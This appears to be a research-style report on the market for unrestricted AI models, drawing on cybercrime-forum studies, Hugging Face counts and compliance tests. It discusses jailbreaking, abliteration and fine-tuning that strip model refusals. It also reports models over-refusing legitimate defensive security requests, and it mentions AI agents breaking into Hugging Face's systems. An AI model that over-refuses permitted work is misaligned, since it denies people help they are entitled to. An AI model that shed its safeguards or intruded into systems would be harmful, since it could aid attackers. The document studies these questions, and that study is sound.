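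IDC's correlation between piracy and malware may also be partly circular. According to Alyias and colleagues, key generators, which are used to activate pirated software, were the threat that Microsoft's security products reported most often in the first half of 2012, and they ranked in the top ten in 98% of the 105 countries or regions covered. IDC's malware figures for 2013 came from the same series of Microsoft reports. If those figures also counted key generators, they were partly measuring piracy.

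According to IDC, piracy could also lead to infection because some people with pirated software avoid security updates for fear of being caught, which leaves known weaknesses open to attackers. This could be a real risk of piracy, but it has no close equivalent for someone who uses an unofficial chatbot in an up-to-date browser.

### How criminals make money from cracks

These weaknesses do not mean that malicious cracks are rare or harmless. Some criminals specialize in them, often to spread infostealers, which are programs that copy passwords, cryptocurrency keys and session cookies. A session cookie keeps a user logged in to a website, so a thief who copies one may be able to get into the account without the password.

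Trend Micro's *Websites Hosting Cracks Spread Malware, Adware* (2021) traced infections from crack sites to "pay-per-install" networks, in which one criminal pays another for each computer where a program is installed. The people running the crack site don't need to write malware or know how to use a stolen password. Trend Micro found that the networks were spreading CopperStealer, which searches browsers for saved credentials and cookies.

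Avast was protecting roughly 10,000 of its users a day from the campaign it described, which used password-protected archives. Most of these users were in Brazil, India, Indonesia and France. The figure counts blocked attacks on one company's customers, so the number of successful infections could be higher or lower.

People who re-upload a crack can add malware to it, as Gen Digital warned. reverse.put.as' *cracking the crackers* (2025), which examined cracked apps, says that piracy groups' original releases may well be clean, but that people at each later step have an incentive to add something. This could help explain why IDC found such different rates on websites and peer-to-peer networks in 2006. The groups also disguise the code of their own cracks to keep rivals from copying them, so even a clean crack can be hard to inspect.

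Criminals also disguise malware as free software. Alyias and colleagues found 35 families of malware using the file name of an installer for Adobe Flash Player, which was free. In Russia and Ukraine, the most common threat was a family of fake installers that got people to send an expensive text message, sometimes for free programs. Criminals will imitate any program that enough people want, so removing restrictions on an AI product would not stop them.

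### What carries over to AI

Among gray-market AI products, cracked or fake applications are the most similar to pirated software. In both cases, the user downloads an installer from a stranger, may dismiss an antivirus warning, and gives the program access to everything on the computer. A criminal who already spreads infostealers through fake copies of Photoshop can reuse the same malware and pay-per-install network, changing only the product name.

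The malware risk could be even higher for cracked AI clients than for ordinary cracks. Some Photoshop cracks work, but altering an AI client cannot by itself unlock a paid model, so fake cracks face little competition from working ones. This argument is based on incentives, not a measured infection rate. Applying IDC's "one in three" figure to AI installers would also be a guess.

Studies of pirated software are a poor guide to unofficial chatbots on websites, because antivirus scans don't detect the chatbots' main dangers, fraud and the theft of conversations. Studies of piracy websites are somewhat relevant because an unofficial chatbot's site could also carry malicious advertisements. But those piracy sites attracted visitors with free films and television, and many made their money from advertising, while a relay that charges for access has another source of income.

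Scans of cracks don't show how often files of model weights contain hidden code. The 2006 gap between websites and peer-to-peer networks is more relevant to models, because strangers repackage so many of them and the gap suggests that how a file is distributed may matter as much as its purpose.

The piracy studies also do not test the first half of the economic argument, that restrictions push people to unofficial sources. They examined pirated programs, people who already visited infringing sites, and countries with different piracy rates. None followed a group of users before and after a company raised its prices or tightened its license checks. Even Telang's study, the strongest of them, can only help estimate the danger to people who use unofficial sources, not how many of them went there because of a restriction.

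## Who looks for unrestricted models and why: forum and usage studies

Cybercrime forums are a convenient place to study demand for unrestricted models because people ask for them there in public. A novelist annoyed by a chatbot's refusals has no reason to join such a forum. Researchers can so observe criminal demand more easily than lawful demand, but that doesn't mean criminals make up most of the market.

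### How researchers sampled the forums

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They kept every thread with a post containing a term such as "GPT", "Claude" or "LLM" (large language model). After removing threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, they had 97,895 threads running to December 10, 2025.

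This number probably overstates how much forum members talked about AI. The search terms included "model" and "prompt", which have other meanings, and one passing mention was enough to include a long thread. Software then sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of which concerned AI. Those topics never had more than 100 threads a month, but this is an undercount, because the software failed to assign 43.7% of threads on six boards devoted to AI to any topic.

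Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads. They picked 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random across topics. A language model flagged the other 2,603 as likely to discuss "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain-language instructions) or its use in hacking, and about 80% of the flagged threads were relevant. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

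The model selected four fifths of the main sample, and Hughes and colleagues warn that its selections alone would have been badly misleading. The random samples contained far more about spam websites, romance scams and get-rich-quick schemes. The main findings are the researchers' judgments from reading all the samples, not estimates of how many forum members wanted an unrestricted model.

### Criminal chatbots, jailbreaks and resold accounts

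Many forum members asked for free access to criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, but few described doing anything useful with them. Some posted conversations to show that a chatbot would discuss crime, usually in very general terms. Others complained that the chatbots couldn't produce working code without a lot of expert help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these products had helped beginners learn to hack or build working tools.

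People claiming to be the developers of one well-known criminal chatbot largely agreed with the critics. After withdrawing it, they wrote that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. They also said that their product used GPT-J 6B, an open model that others could run themselves.

Discussion of criminal chatbots declined after early 2024, and forum members talked more about jailbreaking mainstream models. Cisco Talos says criminals might prefer jailbreaking because larger uncensored models need powerful hardware and many sellers of criminal chatbots are frauds. If so, some customers return to official products because of fraud in the gray market, which the economic argument tends to overlook.

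A study of the dark web forum Dread also suggests that when criminals talk about AI, they mostly talk about ordinary AI. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched about 373,000 posts and comments in nine fraud-related communities, posted between February 2018 and January 2026. Only 0.30% contained an AI term, and 62% of those were in a single hacking community. Mainstream models and general terms such as "LLM" accounted for 968 matches, compared with 109 for the names of criminal chatbots.

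Sundriyal and colleagues take the 109 matches as a sign that these products have a measurable presence, but a match could just as easily come from somebody asking whether WormGPT is a scam. The search terms also left out "uncensored" and DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models, so the study may have missed some interest in unrestricted models.

Jailbreaking also became harder. From late 2024, forum members complained that working jailbreaks were difficult to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many thought DeepSeek's restrictions were looser than those of American models. Others turned to jailbreaks for models they could run offline. These jailbreaks last longer, but the models were slower, generally much less capable and demanding to run.

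Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails, their term for behavior restrictions, add enough friction to limit large-scale misuse by beginners, even though a motivated attacker can get past them. They also point to people who sold fake nude images of real women, including one who asked $1 per image in 2023. These sales suggest that customers could not easily make the images themselves, and the researchers propose tracking prices to see whether restrictions are working.

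Jailbreaks soon stop working, which is good evidence that safeguards create friction but weaker evidence that this friction prevented much crime. Beginners who did get unrestricted models seem to have achieved little with them, so their lack of skill may have mattered more than the refusals. Skilled forum members mostly used AI to fix errors and write routine code, which ordinary chatbots will do without a jailbreak.

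Some forum members were trying to get around restrictions on access to mainstream models, not the models' refusals. Some kept reaching their usage limits and looked for cheap premium accounts, while others wanted help getting around bans. Hughes and colleagues describe a lively trade in resold accounts. They found an increase in threads about reselling OpenAI credit a few months after ChatGPT's release, but their data don't show how much the trade grew after that.

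### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. Forum members had widely adopted Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers had, mostly to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. People also asked for new services, such as removing the watermarks that AI companies add to images.

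Jailbreaks remained in demand but had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to AI companies' fairly successful efforts to block simpler ones.

They also noticed an increase in obvious scams, as did forum members. Most were fake offers of resold Claude access or upgrades to its "max" plan. This is direct evidence that demand for unofficial access attracts fraud, but it doesn't show that tighter restrictions caused the increase. Mentions of Claude rose rapidly in early 2026, and scammers may simply have followed a popular product.

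The update deserves less weight than the original study. A language model selected 548 of the 575 threads, so at most 27 came only from the random and keyword samples. Hughes and colleagues used random samples to correct the model's bias in the original study, but they had little data for that correction in the update.

### The rise in attacks since September

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on computer security, announced in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, organizations in several sectors were reporting incidents. Attackers were using programs designed for testing a company's defenses, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. The agency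 attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the spread of these programs, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers are relays that sell access to an API, the connection through which one program uses another.

Hughes and colleagues had found little discussion of AI agents carrying out attacks, and their main advice was not to panic. The difference may be partly due to timing, because their data stopped in July, two months before the rise the NCSC describes. Open models were also improving quickly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called them extremely useful for organizing various offensive tasks. It cited an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 performed competitively on structured security tasks but was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards, came out in August. Martin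 does not say which models the attackers used, so any link with that release is speculative.

The two accounts also agree on much. The NCSC saw attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. The agency thought good security practice could prevent nearly all of them.

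Martin gives no count of the attacks, so it is hard to judge how large the rise was. The NCSC's warning is also weak evidence about why attackers chose unofficial products. An open model may appeal to them because it rarely refuses, because it is cheap or because no company can watch them use it. Only the first reason has much to do with behavior restrictions.

### Skilled and silent users

Forum studies can miss people who don't post. The data that Sundriyal and colleagues collected from Dread, for example, leave out people who only read the forum. Among users who did post, the 8.8% who were active across at least three stages of fraud wrote 48.4% of the collected posts and comments. The typical account outside this group was active for less than a day.

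Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so they could not see invitation-only groups or private messages. They argue that a major breakthrough would still have left traces, such as tools for sale, tutorials or boasting. This argument is reasonable for products aimed at beginners, who need instructions and a seller, but weaker for skilled attackers, who can set up an open model without help and have little reason to tell competitors about it.

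Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that several elite forums added AI sections to attract specialists. Some members offered to set up models for others at an hourly rate. People discussing malware there still stressed that turning AI-generated code into a working attack takes expertise. So some skilled criminals do discuss AI, and their comments partly support the finding that AI helps people who already know what they are doing.

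AI companies' own records are incomplete for a different reason. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models. Sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Someone who runs an open model privately and never mentions it on a forum would appear in neither forum data nor company records, and might be discovered only after an attack.

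The forum studies therefore probably understate skilled criminals' use of open models, though it is unclear by how much. They describe beginners more accurately, and beginners are also more likely to pay a stranger for a criminal chatbot and get cheated.

### Security workers whose requests are refused

Security work is a lawful use for which refusals have been measured well. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, analyzed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams there defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The study tested three models from 2024.

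| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by using software to look for telltale phrases, and they counted vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as well as outright refusals. The share of students who got no help at all was therefore presumably lower than 12.2%.

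The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the requests came from real students doing different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect what they were asking for. Simple features such as these words predicted individual refusals poorly, and a measure of the request's overall meaning did much better. The models seem to have refused requests because they broadly resembled harmful ones, which is a problem for defenders because they have to discuss attacks to stop them.

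The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorized to do the work, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. A model may treat the claim as a trick, since people attempting jailbreaks often pretend to be security researchers. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of this drop could be due to chance if they retried only the refused requests, because a model may answer on a second try even with the same wording.

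The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorization. This figure is very weak evidence because, judging from the published percentages, there were only about ten such requests. The comparison of 21.8% with 11.6% is more reliable because about 140 requests claimed authorization.

These rates should not be applied to the models of late 2026. Newer models may be better at recognizing defensive work, but companies have also added filters that deliberately block some of it. Anthropic's verification program now lets defenders prove who they are, which they cannot do in a prompt. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers also consider a request's technical complexity, its value to defenders, its potential for harm and how often legitimate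 users would make it. Under such a policy, a model would not refuse a routine defensive question merely because it mentions an exploit.

A defender whose request is refused by one model may not need the gray market. In this test, the ordinary version of Llama, with its safeguards intact, refused about a third as often as Claude. Students could also reword a request or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defensive agents, which may not be able to do either and could leave a system exposed.

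They also argue that attackers avoid this burden by using jailbreaks or unrestricted models. The forum evidence suggests this is too simple, since beginners found jailbreaks short-lived and offline models disappointing. The argument is more plausible for skilled attackers, who can choose a capable open model, while a defender's employer may allow only approved products.

Cisco Talos describes an uncensored model that its makers advertise to corporate security teams and that is also popular with criminals. Hughes and colleagues found forum members asking for free access to this model. Because the same product can serve both groups, a download or subscription alone is weak evidence of what a user intends to do.

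### Fiction, companionship, privacy and lectures

Other lawful motives are harder to measure. Hartford defended uncensored models partly by citing fiction, and a writer may reasonably object when a chatbot won't let a character do something cruel. The writer needs convincing portrayals of wrongdoing, but not necessarily accurate instructions for it. A modest change to an official product's rules could satisfy much of this demand.

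Erotic role-play is harder for official products to accommodate if the company has decided not to offer sexual content. Some indirect evidence of demand for it comes from romance scammers, whom Hughes and colleagues found complaining that potential victims were turning to chatbots for romance and sex instead. However, the scammers were guessing at why their income was falling, and the chatbots may have been official products. Yuan and colleagues' study of companion users in China is better evidence that some people will look elsewhere when a provider withdraws a companion.

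Privacy is a good reason to run a model on one's own computer, whether the user is a doctor with patient records or a criminal avoiding the police. But an ordinary open-weight model run locally is just as private as an uncensored one, so privacy alone is not a reason to choose an uncensored model. A paid relay is a poor choice for users who want privacy, because its operator can read every conversation.

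Some people dislike being lectured. Even when a chatbot answers their question in full, they may prefer one that doesn't add a paragraph about ethics. Campbell and colleagues treated ethical disclaimers as signs of refusal and did not report them separately, so their figures can't show how common this annoyance is or whether it drives anyone away.

None of these studies measures the shares of lawful and criminal users. Hughes and colleagues and Sundriyal and colleagues studied cybercrime forums, while Campbell and colleagues studied authorized defenders, so their choice of sample largely determined the kind of user they found. Posting on a crime forum doesn't prove a criminal purpose, since most of the AI coding success stories that Hughes and colleagues read before 2026 concerned members' day jobs or hobbies. 10a Labs' classification of GitHub applications can't establish the shares of users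 either, because one application may have a single user or thousands.

A useful estimate would require a random sample of people who download uncensored models or pay for unofficial access, and a way to get honest answers from the criminals among them. Without such an estimate, it is hard to judge how serious an objection displacement is, because the economic argument mainly concerns harmless users.

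## Uncensored models on public hubs: counts and tests

Because model hubs are public, researchers can count the uncensored models on them without finding their users. Most of this work concerns Hugging Face, where counts range from about 3,500 to 11,600, mainly because researchers disagree about what "uncensored" means and whether to count copies as separate models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories there, each of which usually holds one model's files, and found five malicious models.

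### Inferring what a model is from its relatives

Many people who upload a model don't say whether it refuses requests. Testing every model is impractical because Hugging Face has hundreds of thousands of language models and each takes at least ten minutes to install. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead looked at how models are related. People usually make an uncensored model from an existing one by further training, weight editing, merging or compression. If the parent model was uncensored, or the new training data contained no refusals, the result is probably uncensored too.

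The researchers collected 17,104 language models, most of them by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored", "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "lewd". They then built a graph linking each model to its parent models and training data. They treated 2,436 models as known cases. Half carried an "uncensored" tag or appeared in a directory of uncensored models, and the other half came from organizations that described their safety training. A neural network learned from the known cases to classify the rest, using each model's description and those of its relatives. It classed 11,598 models as uncensored.

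The network's predictions matched the known labels about 99% of the time. But those labels also came from descriptions, and a model tagged "uncensored" is easy to tell from a company's official release. The network was meant to classify less obvious models, where it could easily be less accurate. Even among the known cases, it misclassified Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary model with safety training whose description includes a warning that its output may be unpredictable.

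Lin and colleagues also tested 106 models, 12 made by each of four methods plus the parent models, by sending each one 55 harmful requests. The 84 models classed as uncensored answered 69.3% of the requests, compared with 23.1% for the 22 classed as censored. A reply counted as an answer if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases, so nonsense could pass. However, the two groups also differed widely when two language models rated the replies for harmfulness, with averages above 4 out of 5 for the uncensored group and below 2 for the censored one.

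| How people made the model | Requests the parent models answered | Requests the new models answered |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Further training and abliteration removed most refusals, while merging and compression mostly preserved the parent models' behavior. This supports inferring a model's behavior from its relatives. Lin and colleagues overstate the result by saying that the test confirmed all 84 models as uncensored, since these models still refused almost a third of the requests on average.

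### Ordinary models in the count

Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral, is the most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads. Developers often download a base model to build something else, so its popularity is weak evidence of demand for a chatbot that answers everything.

Four others among the ten most downloaded models are also base models, from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families, and two more are Mistral's ordinary instruction-following models. Together, these seven have about 73 million downloads. The study's average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million for the whole list, so seven ordinary models account for roughly 40% of the total.

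Compressed copies similarly inflate the number of models. They make up 8,647 of the 11,598, leaving 2,951. That is close to the 3,471 original models that 10a Labs counted in 2026, although the two lists cover different periods and the earlier one includes ordinary models.

### Counting by keyword

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used a program to search Hugging Face for repositories with terms such as "uncensored", "abliterated", "jailbreak", "unsafe" and "roleplay" in their names, tags or descriptions. After removing image generators and other programs that don't write text, Sokhansanj had 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of September 9, 2025.

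A keyword search is easy to check and repeat, but it includes some models that aren't uncensored and misses some that are. A model made for fantasy games may match "roleplay" and still refuse to explain how to make a bomb. A model trained to resist jailbreaks might match "jailbreak". The search would also miss an altered model whose maker used none of the terms.

The 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, though figures were missing for almost a tenth of the repositories. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million. Hugging Face had over two million models at the time, so uncensored models were a small part of the hub by both number and downloads.

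The five most popular accounts had 60.6% of downloads, and the top 20 had 85.8%. The paper's summary attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, but this must be a slip, because the top 20 had more than that and are only about 1.5% of the 1,303 accounts. Sokhansanj thinks users prefer accounts with established reputations. If so, a typical download is probably safer than a randomly chosen file, which weakens the comparison with a market full of anonymous cheats. But anyone who took over a popular account could reach a lot of people.

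### The 2026 counts

NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. It also cited research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), which found that abliterated models outnumbered those altered in other ways. A year earlier, Lin and colleagues had found the reverse, with 548 abliterated models and 1,620 made by training. The automated tool that came into use in November 2025 probably explains some of this change. But Lin's team counted compressed copies separately, whatever the original model was, so the two comparisons don't match exactly.

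Two other counts relied on tags. *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, published in July 2026 by the security vendor ThreatDown, counted more than 6,000 models that their publishers had tagged with terms such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Stokel-Walker's figure for the same month was more than 6,500, which also included models tagged with the name of a popular tool for removing refusals.

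| Source | Date of data | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models that software inferred to be uncensored, including compressed copies and some ordinary models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" | More than 6,000 |
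| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | More than 6,500 |
| 10a Labs | 2026 | Original uncensored models, without repackaged versions | 3,471 |

The later counts in the table are lower because they are based on narrower definitions, so they don't show a decline. The 6,000 abliterated models probably include many copies, since 10a Labs found far fewer originals of every kind.

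Estimates of growth also depend on the definition used. ThreatDown found that publishers added 75 models in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, an elevenfold increase. Yet Lin and colleagues had counted 872 new models in March 2025 alone. Combining the two counts would show a collapse in the spring of 2025 that almost certainly never happened. A single count can still show a trend if its definition stays the same. The rise in labeled models is probably real, since 10a Labs also found rapid growth, although some of it may come from publishers using the labels more often.

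### Why downloads are not people

ThreatDown also reported 22 million downloads in 30 days for the 6,000 models it counted. That is about half the all-time total Sokhansanj counted up to September 2025. Demand may have surged, but the download count doesn't mean there were 22 million users, or even one million.

Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model. As Sokhansanj explains, someone who runs a model on a rented cloud machine may have to download it again whenever a new machine starts. A developer whose software starts a new machine every hour could add 720 downloads in 30 days. Downloads can also undercount users, because a website operator can download a model once and serve thousands of customers.

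Sokhansanj considered such hosting rare after finding only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But OpenRouter is a mainstream service. Lin and colleagues searched directories of AI tools, including two that specialize in sexual chatbots, and found 52 websites using uncensored models.

Copies add much more to the number of models than to the number of downloads. Sokhansanj found signs of compression in 47.5% of repositories, which had only 10.1% of downloads. The second figure looks too low, because the busiest account, which appears to convert other people's models systematically, had 21.5% of all downloads. Sokhansanj left a third of the repositories out of this comparison because their labels were unclear, which may explain the gap.

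### What the models are for

Makers usually describe what their models are for, and Lin and colleagues sorted these descriptions by keyword. About 44% of the models were described as being for uncensored content in general, 30% for "NSFW" role-play and 20% for "NSFW" stories. Only 413 models, or less than 4%, were for offensive security work. Many models fell into more than one category.

These figures suggest a much less criminal market than the one on cybercrime forums, but the search terms exaggerate the difference, because a search for "NSFW" and "lewd" will find a lot of erotica. A model with ten downloads also counts the same as one with a million. The figures still show that hobbyists supply a large number of models for sexual content and fiction, two lawful uses that were hardly observable in the forum studies.

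The websites have a similar mix. Of the 52 that used uncensored models, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most also offered ordinary models. Nearly half used a model whose license forbids commercial use, so their operators were violating the license.

One of these sites, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and charged subscribers between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. It hid the origin of two freely available models by giving them new names, such as "LLMv1 (NSFW)". Subscribers were paying partly for models they could have downloaded, but also for hosting, which costs money and saves them the trouble of running the models themselves. In 2024, hackers stole data from the site, putting its users' privacy at risk. Some of the stolen prompts described child sexual abuse.

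Lin and colleagues also read the code and descriptions of 229 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models. Most were benign programs for running a chatbot at home. The team classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for role-play or storytelling. This share isn't directly comparable with the quarter that 10a Labs classed as malicious, because 10a Labs used an automated classifier, while two people checked each application for Lin's team.

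### How often altered models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones with 50 unsafe requests. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. A program chose the altered models by taking one large, preferably recent model from each family that could run on a single machine, so the 20 were not a random sample. GPT-5 judged the replies. In a sample of 300, its decisions on whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

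The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and Lin's team found a similar one with different models and requests. The baseline, which is the average for unaltered models, is less certain because it rests on only five models. One of them, a smaller model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its own R1 model, complied with 39% of requests. Without it, the average would be about 14%.

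Whether a request is unsafe also depends on who is asking and where. At least a quarter of the 50 requests concerned Chinese rules. One asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and few people outside China would object to a chatbot writing it. But the altered models also complied with most of the requests for clearly harmful instructions, which the unaltered models almost always refused.

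Size made little difference to how readily a model answered, though smaller models may give less informed answers. A model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of several larger ones. This matters to home users because the most common size in Sokhansanj's collection, about 8 billion parameters, fits on a good consumer graphics card.

Compliance rates don't measure whether answers are correct. In Sokhansanj's test, even a partial answer counted as compliance, and a model that confidently gave useless instructions would score as well as one that gave accurate ones. Stokel-Walker describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which show that a model can be much more willing than able to carry out harmful requests. With its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In a separate test of skill, it produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities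 in 12% of attempts. That rate is still high enough to concern browser makers, because an attacker can keep trying.

### What a model loses with its refusals

Sokhansanj argues that people can remove a model's refusals without making it less capable, because only about 3% of the altered models' replies were errors or nonsense. This shows that the models still write coherently. The study didn't test whether they had become less capable, which would have required giving the altered and original versions the same ordinary tasks.

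A 2026 comparison did this for one abliterated copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, chosen because it was popular, with about 216,000 downloads.

| Test | Original model | Abliterated copy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 40.3% | 34.5% |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | 58.3% | 51.4% |

The drop on MMLU is so small that it may be chance. Scores fell much more on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions to which a popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Arditi and colleagues noticed the same pattern when they introduced the technique in 2024. One possible reason is that contradicting a popular belief is a little like refusing, so an edit that weakens one also weakens the other, but neither comparison tested this.

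One model and two tests are too few to establish how much damage abliteration usually does. The copy's maker described the method as crude, so a more careful edit might do less damage, though attempts on the largest models have often done more. Still, the result points to a risk that buyers could easily overlook, because they can see at once that a model has stopped refusing but not that it has become more likely to repeat a myth. This is a particular concern for the 390 models on Lin's list that makers advertised for medical advice or anatomy.

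### A test of usefulness to terrorists

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tried to measure both willingness and usefulness in a pilot published in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers judged usefulness by uplift, which is how much more a reply offered than a competent person could find through ordinary web searches in a similar amount of time.

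About a third of the replies gave real help beyond what a web search would provide. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. Two models in the sample, both publicly available copies without safeguards, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The ordinary models' results are at least as important for the gray market, because they suggest that someone willing to lie may get a fair amount of help without an uncensored model. These models complied with 17% of requests when the testers stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the testers asked for the same thing but claimed to be researchers. Campbell and colleagues had found almost the opposite in security work, where students who said they were authorized got more refusals. Both results may be right, since the models and tasks were different,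 but together they suggest that developers have not found a reliable way to handle claims about a user's purpose.

Whether a model was open or closed didn't predict its score very well. The two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. But anyone who downloads Falcon3 can remove its safeguards.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because it asked single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. Real users can rephrase a request or keep pressing. That is a fair point about refusals, but the pilot didn't measure whether anyone could use the answers to carry out a plan. The organization also offers to work with developers on this kind of testing, so it has some incentive to find a need for it.

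A larger round in October covered more than 130 systems, and 60% failed, according to *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026). That figure is the share of systems that failed, while July's was the share of replies that gave help, so the two don't show that safeguards had become worse.

### How far open models trail closed ones

An uncensored model can't be much better than the open-weight model it came from, so its value to a buyer depends partly on how far open models lag behind the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026, NPR cited the International AI Safety Report, which put the gap at less than a year.

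More recent estimates of the gap between open and closed models are shorter. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used general benchmark scores and put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind. The cybersecurity and general estimates are compatible because a model can lag further in one field than in others.

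A gap of a few months can still be large in practice. In July, British and American government testers tried an earlier model, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. It completed 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. That difference would matter to an attacker who needs to complete the attack, but probably not to a novelist who wants a convincing murderer, since last spring's best chatbots could already write one.

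Some defenders also find an open model good enough. When Hugging Face's security team investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, it first gave the attack logs to a leading commercial model, whose safeguards blocked the analysis. According to ThreatDown, the team then switched to an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept the sensitive data in-house. Here a behavior restriction clearly drove a legitimate user to a substitute. But the substitute was lawful and the team ran it itself, so the switch didn't expose the team to a dishonest seller.

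The best open models are far too large for most people to run at home. The estimates of a three-to-seven-month lag therefore don't apply to the 8-billion-parameter models that dominate the hub, which are further behind the official products. By November 11, according to Stokel-Walker, a developer was already advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face. To use a model of that size, most buyers would have to rent expensive hardware or send their requests to a stranger's server.

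## Test purchases of criminal chatbots

Anyone can download a free model and test it, but testing a paid chatbot usually means buying it. Few researchers have done this with chatbots sold to criminals, and the most thorough attempt dates from 2023. Lin, Cui and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums for terms related to language models and reported the results in *Malla* (2024), named after their term for malicious applications built on such models. (Zilong Lin also led the later count of uncensored models on Hugging Face.) Of the 13,353 listings they collected, only 25 advertised a chatbot for crime. Those 25 listings offered 14 different services, and a single seller had posted 11 of the listings.

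The listings advertised malicious code from all 14 services and phishing emails from ten. Most of the services charged a monthly fee, from $64.98 for EscapeGPT to $199 for BLACKHATGPT. Others sold messages in bundles or charged a one-time fee. Lin and colleagues call these prices cheap because a ready-made computer worm cost $399 on the same kind of forum. But the comparison overstates how cheap the chatbots were, because the worm was supposedly a finished program, while a chatbot's customer still had to get working code out of it.

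### Orders that never arrived

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically once a cryptocurrency payment went through, but they received nothing. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do and refused to deal with them.

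Three failures in ten paid orders is at best a rough indication of the failure rate. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. Some sellers may also have guessed that they were dealing with researchers. But the problem wasn't limited to one team. Forum members reported similar experiences with WormGPT and FraudGPT, and Cisco Talos later failed to get a working copy of FraudGPT too.

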